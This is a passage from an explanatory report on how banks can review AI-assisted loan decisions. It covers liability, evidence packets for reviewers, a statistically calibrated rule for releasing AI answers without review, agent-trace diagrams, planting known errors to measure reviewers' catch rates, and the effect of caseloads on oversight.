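The contract also can't take away the rights of an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused, because the applicant never agreed to the limit on the supplier's liability. Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules. If a bank and a credit agency were involved in the same unlawful processing and both were responsible for the damage, each is liable to the applicant for all of it. Whichever pays the full amount can then recover the other's share.

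The law can thus hold two companies each fully responsible to the applicant while dividing the cost between them. Kiener similarly argues that several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm. The applicant doesn't have to work out whether the bank or the agency contributed more, but they do have to prove a breach and the damage it caused. A shop that never got its loan may find it hard to show how much it would have earned.

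## Review procedures that catch errors

If a bank catches the wrong revenue figure before approving the shop loan, nobody has to argue about who bears the loss. A review designed to catch such errors has five steps.

| Step | Error it can catch | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the input | Revenue that contradicts the tax return | Clearing false alarms | The applicant altered the tax return too |
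| Show the source beside the value | A mistyped or misread figure | Storing and linking page images | The screen shows the wrong line or year |
| Send uncertain or costly cases to a person | A problem that takes judgment or a phone call to find | The officer's time | The system is confident about a wrong figure |
| Record the person's judgment | An officer's habit of accepting errors or spoiling good files | Time to write, and staff to read the records | Officers enter stock phrases |
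| Check the outcome later | A fault that shows only across many loans | Months of waiting | Refused applicants have no repayment record |

The first step could have caught the error in the shop loan. Software that compares the clerk's 840,000 with the 480,000 on the tax return would flag the file before the AI system scores it. The difference of 360,000 suggests that the clerk swapped two digits, because swapping neighboring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. But a mismatch can be harmless, for example when the form and the return cover different years. If harmless mismatches turn up in 3% of 10,000 files, staff have 300 false alarms to clear.

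The last step comes too late for this loan, and a default doesn't prove that the revenue was wrong. The bank can find such errors sooner by checking a random sample of approved files against the original documents. This also finds wrong figures in loans that borrowers are repaying.

### What the reviewer sees

In November 2026 Lonkar set out a detailed version of these steps for software that reads financial documents. For each value the software extracts, the reviewer gets an evidence packet containing:

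- the value, and the exact text on the page
- an image of the place it came from
- any rule the software used to convert it
- the row, column and account or company it belongs to
- the software's confidence
- the result of any consistency check

Lonkar's example is a made-up bank statement with a payroll payment of 480,000. The balance is 2,610,250 before the payment and 2,130,250 after it. The software reads the payment as money coming in, which would make the new balance 3,090,250, so the balance check fails and the record goes to a person. The packet shows the original line and column, so the reviewer can tell whether the software misread the minus sign, converted it wrongly or took the number from the wrong column. The system doesn't post the payment to the accounts until someone settles the question.

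An evidence packet can't reveal a private loan that the applicant never mentioned, because there is no extracted value to attach evidence to. It can also mislead a reviewer who doesn't notice that the revenue in the image is from last year.

Lonkar's rule for choosing which values a person should review is:

q < 1 − r − c/L

Here q is the chance that the value is right, r is the chance that it is still wrong after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. If a review costs 50 and r is 1%, a value that could cause a loss of 20,000 needs review when the software's confidence in it is below 98.75%. If the possible loss is only 1,000, the threshold falls to 94%. The rule doesn't help with the clerk's mistake, because the clerk typed 840,000 and the software's confidence that it read that number correctly can be 99.9%.

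### Four outcomes of a review

Lonkar wants the bank to record what the reviewer did, when and why, and to sort the results into four outcomes. In the table, the software has misread the shop's tax return. The last column uses the attentive officer from the earlier example of 10,000 files.

| Outcome | Example | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error corrected | The officer changes 840,000 to 480,000 | 80 |
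| Machine error accepted | The officer leaves 840,000 | 120 |
| Correct output needlessly changed | The software had 480,000 and the officer changes it | 49 |
| Case escalated | Two documents disagree, so the officer asks a specialist | None in this example |

The officer also leaves 9,751 correct files unchanged. These aren't among the four outcomes, but the bank has to count them to calculate the false-override rate of 49 in 9,800. It also has to decide how to count cases where an officer replaces one wrong number with another.

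When an officer accepts an answer during review, the bank can't yet tell whether it is correct. It can find out only by having someone recheck a sample of the files, preferably someone who can't see the first officer's decision.

Lonkar tested none of this. The documents are fictitious, no reviewer used an evidence packet, and nobody measured whether the packets save time or catch errors. The paper does prove mathematically that a good average score can hide an important failure. Software that reads 99 of 100 fields correctly scores 99% even if the one it misreads is the shop's revenue. Lonkar would therefore set separate error limits for critical items such as amounts, signs and currencies, and let the software run unattended only if it meets every limit. The paper also proves its rule for choosing what to review, but a bank can't use the rule without measuring r, its own reviewers' remaining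 error rate.

### Releasing answers without review

A bank that wants people to skip reviewing some answers needs evidence that those answers are reliable. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) propose a way to get this evidence when one AI model, the generator, writes an answer and a second, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The generator can then revise the answer and resubmit it.

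A release rule has two settings, a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. It releases the first answer that reaches the score in time and sends the task to a person if none does. The method chooses the settings as follows:

1. The organisation sets the highest error rate it will tolerate among released answers (α) and the risk it will accept of choosing a rule that exceeds it (δ). It also fixes a list of possible minimum scores and the number of expert evaluations it can afford.
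2. For each pilot task, the method picks a minimum score at random and runs the two models until an answer passes or the rounds run out.
3. An expert judges each answer that passes. The pilot ends when the experts have made the planned number of judgments.
4. For each pair of settings, the method counts the answers the rule would have released (R) and the errors among them (B). It then calculates how likely B or fewer errors would be if the true error rate were α.
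5. It approves the pairs for which this probability is low enough, using a stricter standard because it tests many pairs at once.
6. It selects the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it approves none, people handle every task.

For example, if the tolerance is 5% and 100 released answers contain no errors, the probability in step 4 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. That is strong evidence that the true error rate is below 5%.

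The method guarantees, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, that the chosen rule's error rate among released answers is at most α. This holds even if the verifier's scores are uninformative, since a poor verifier only leaves more work for people. But the pilot tasks must be independent and come from the same population as later ones, and neither model may change, so a bank would have to start again if its supplier updated one. The method also assumes that the experts are always right. If they overlook half of the wrong answers, a rule certified at 5% could be wrong 10% of the time. And because the guarantee covers only the average error rate, the rate on the largest loans could be much higher.

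Cho and Sun tested the method on MultiHiertt, a set of questions about company reports. One asks how fast a company's service sales grew in the year when its product sales were highest, so the model has to pick the right year and business segment before calculating. Over ten rounds, the generator's accuracy rose from 53.6% to 88.65%. Cho and Sun set α at 5% and δ at 10%, repeated the calibration 30 times and tried the chosen rules on 1,000 other questions. They also tested simpler rules that release an answer after several high scores in a row.

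| Release rule | Expert evaluations | Share of questions released | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun's method | 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | None | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | None | 76.90% | 5.72% |
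| Three perfect scores in a row | None | 1.30% | 0% |

The 2.5% is an average of two different results. In 27 of the 30 repetitions the method approved nothing, and in the other three it approved a rule that released 25% of the questions. That rule accepts only a perfect score but allows ten attempts. With 5,000 evaluations, the method chose it 29 times.

At five minutes each, the 5,000 expert evaluations needed to automate a quarter of the questions would take about 417 hours. If checking an answer takes as long as working it out, the organisation would get that time back only after 20,000 further questions.

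The method needs far more evaluations when a rule's true error rate is close to the limit. In a simulation, 600 evaluations were enough when the error rate was five percentage points below the limit, but 16,300 were needed when it was one point below. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this increase. On a harder set of 1,676 questions, the best rule had an observed error rate of 1.48%, but 800 evaluations were never enough to approve it under a 5% limit.

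The researchers used the benchmark's answers, an improved grading program and AI-assisted checks against the original reports, without a panel of financial experts. They dropped 377 questions whose answers they couldn't reliably determine, but a bank would still have to deal with cases like those.

### Seeing the agent's steps

When an AI agent has taken dozens of steps, a reviewer may not know where to look. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns the log of a finished task into a diagram. Each box is a step, and the user can open it to see its input and output.

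In a test reported in September 2026, 20 regular users of AI agents worked on office tasks unrelated to finance. Every task contained an error, either in the instructions or in the agent's work. In 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram, users correctly judged whether the task had succeeded, compared with 7 of 23 with only the chat window.

| Error | Correct with chat only | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|
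| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The agent never wrote to a third spreadsheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old reviews but didn't filter them out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The diagram helped most when the error changed its shape, such as when a branch was missing. It helped little with the fictional place, because the agent had carried out the right step on wrong content. On a loan file, a similar diagram could show that an agent never opened the tax return, but it would be much less likely to reveal that the agent misread a figure on the return.

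Users who compared different sources, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. The researchers didn't assign these habits, so the users who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with. One user who missed an error said the task was like reading a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry".

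Every task in the study had gone wrong, so someone who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. The study therefore provides no false-override rate (how often people reject correct work), which a bank would need to know before buying such a tool.

### Judging the file before seeing the AI's answer

An officer who has to write down a decision before seeing the AI's can't just copy it. Some laboratory research found that this procedure reduces over-reliance, but the best evidence from lending is less encouraging.

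In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real applications. They varied whether participants saw the application or the AI's output first, and whether participants had to estimate the chance of repayment before seeing the other. Neither change systematically affected participants' decisions. However, only a tenth of cases showed the AI's output first, and only a tenth skipped the early estimate, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

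The study also left little room for independent judgment to help, because the AI had all the information people had, and following it every time would have been right 82% of the time. People were right about 68% of the time alone and 70% when they saw the AI's score. They did best, at 74%, when the screen showed only whether the score was above or below 50. That display worked by getting people to follow the AI more often, so it could do harm if a clerk's mistake had already made the score wrong.

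Recording a first judgment is still useful for measuring reliance, and a bank could limit the extra work by asking for it on a random tenth of files.

From the first experiment's data, Dreyfuss and Hoong also predicted that choosing the cutoff separately for each person would improve accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points. They registered a trial to test this, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025). They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan staff, learn from their early decisions, and then give half of them personal cutoffs. The trial was due to end on 14 June 2025, but its registry entry was last updated two weeks before that and lists the trial as ongoing, with no results.

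### Planting known errors

A bank can measure how often a loan officer catches errors by slipping files with known errors into the queue. Lonkar proposes a similar measure, the share of sampled machine errors that reviewers accept, but hasn't tried it. Researchers routinely plant errors in experiments, as Beck and colleagues did with company emissions figures. These experiments show that planted errors can measure how well people review, but they don't show that planting errors improves lending.

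Measuring an officer's catch rate may take more files than a manager expects. If an officer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%. If the officer catches 20 of 50, the range is about 26% to 55%, so even the low end is just above the break-even rate of 24.5% in the earlier example.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If the bank plants only swapped digits, it won't learn how well officers spot a misleading but correctly copied figure. Adding 200 bad files to 10,000 that already contain 200 roughly doubles the error rate, and people tend to find a larger share of rare targets when those targets become more common. The measured catch rate may therefore be too high for ordinary days, though officers who know about the practice may also stay more alert. The bank must stop planted loans before any money goes out and keep them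 out of the data it uses to train models.

### Asking for reasons

Many systems require officers to give a reason only when they override the AI, which makes agreeing easier. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, when each rejection required extra typing. Requiring a reason for agreement too would remove this difference in effort, but it might not improve the decisions.

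The evidence from lending on requiring written reasons is indirect. ASU News links the better decisions in Wang and colleagues' field experiment to encouraging people to question the AI, but the experiment varied the information and explanations people saw, not whether they had to write reasons. At the Chinese small-business lender, long comments were associated with better results, but officers had to give reasons for every decision, so they can't be compared with officers who gave none.

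A useful reason contains a claim that another person can check. "Revenue matches page 2 of the tax return" would be false for the shop loan, and an auditor could discover that in a minute, whereas "Agree with recommendation" gives an auditor nothing to check. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for 10,000 decisions takes about 83 hours. The bank could save most of that time by asking for reasons on every override but only a random tenth of agreements, as long as officers don't know which files it will pick until they have decided. Someone also has to read the reasons properly, which nobody did with the change requests at Two Sigma.

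### Giving officers fewer files

Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value during the busiest hours and when they had fallen behind on approvals. This supports smaller caseloads. However, the researchers didn't assign the workloads, and the lender's approval targets may explain part of the pattern.

Giving loan officers more time per file may not help if they have already decided to trust the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident, and did worse on those cases than the AI alone. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's prediction on the remaining cases added almost nothing. The paper estimates that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, this arrangement would barely beat letting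 the AI decide everything. However, a loan officer can phone people to check information, which the fact-checkers couldn't do.

A bank can shorten the queue without hiring anyone by sending officers fewer files. Reviewing 10,000 files at four minutes each takes 667 hours. In the same time, officers could spend more than 13 minutes on each of 3,000 files. Whether this helps depends on how well the bank chooses the 3,000. The table again uses the attentive officer, whose false-override rate is 0.5%.

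| Files the officer reads | Errors among them | Catch rate | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 200 | 40% | 169 |
| 3,000 chosen at random | 60 | 40% | 191 |
| 3,000 chosen at random, with better reading | 60 | 60% | 179 |
| 3,000 that include most of the errors | 140 | 40% | 158 |

Reading a random 3,000 files catches fewer errors than reading all 10,000 quickly, even if the extra time raises the catch rate to 60%. If the selected files contain 70% of the errors, the officer does better without becoming more skilled at spotting them. The shop loan would probably be among the 7,000 unread files if the bank selected by the AI's confidence, and among the 3,000 read if it selected files whose revenue nobody had compared with a tax return.
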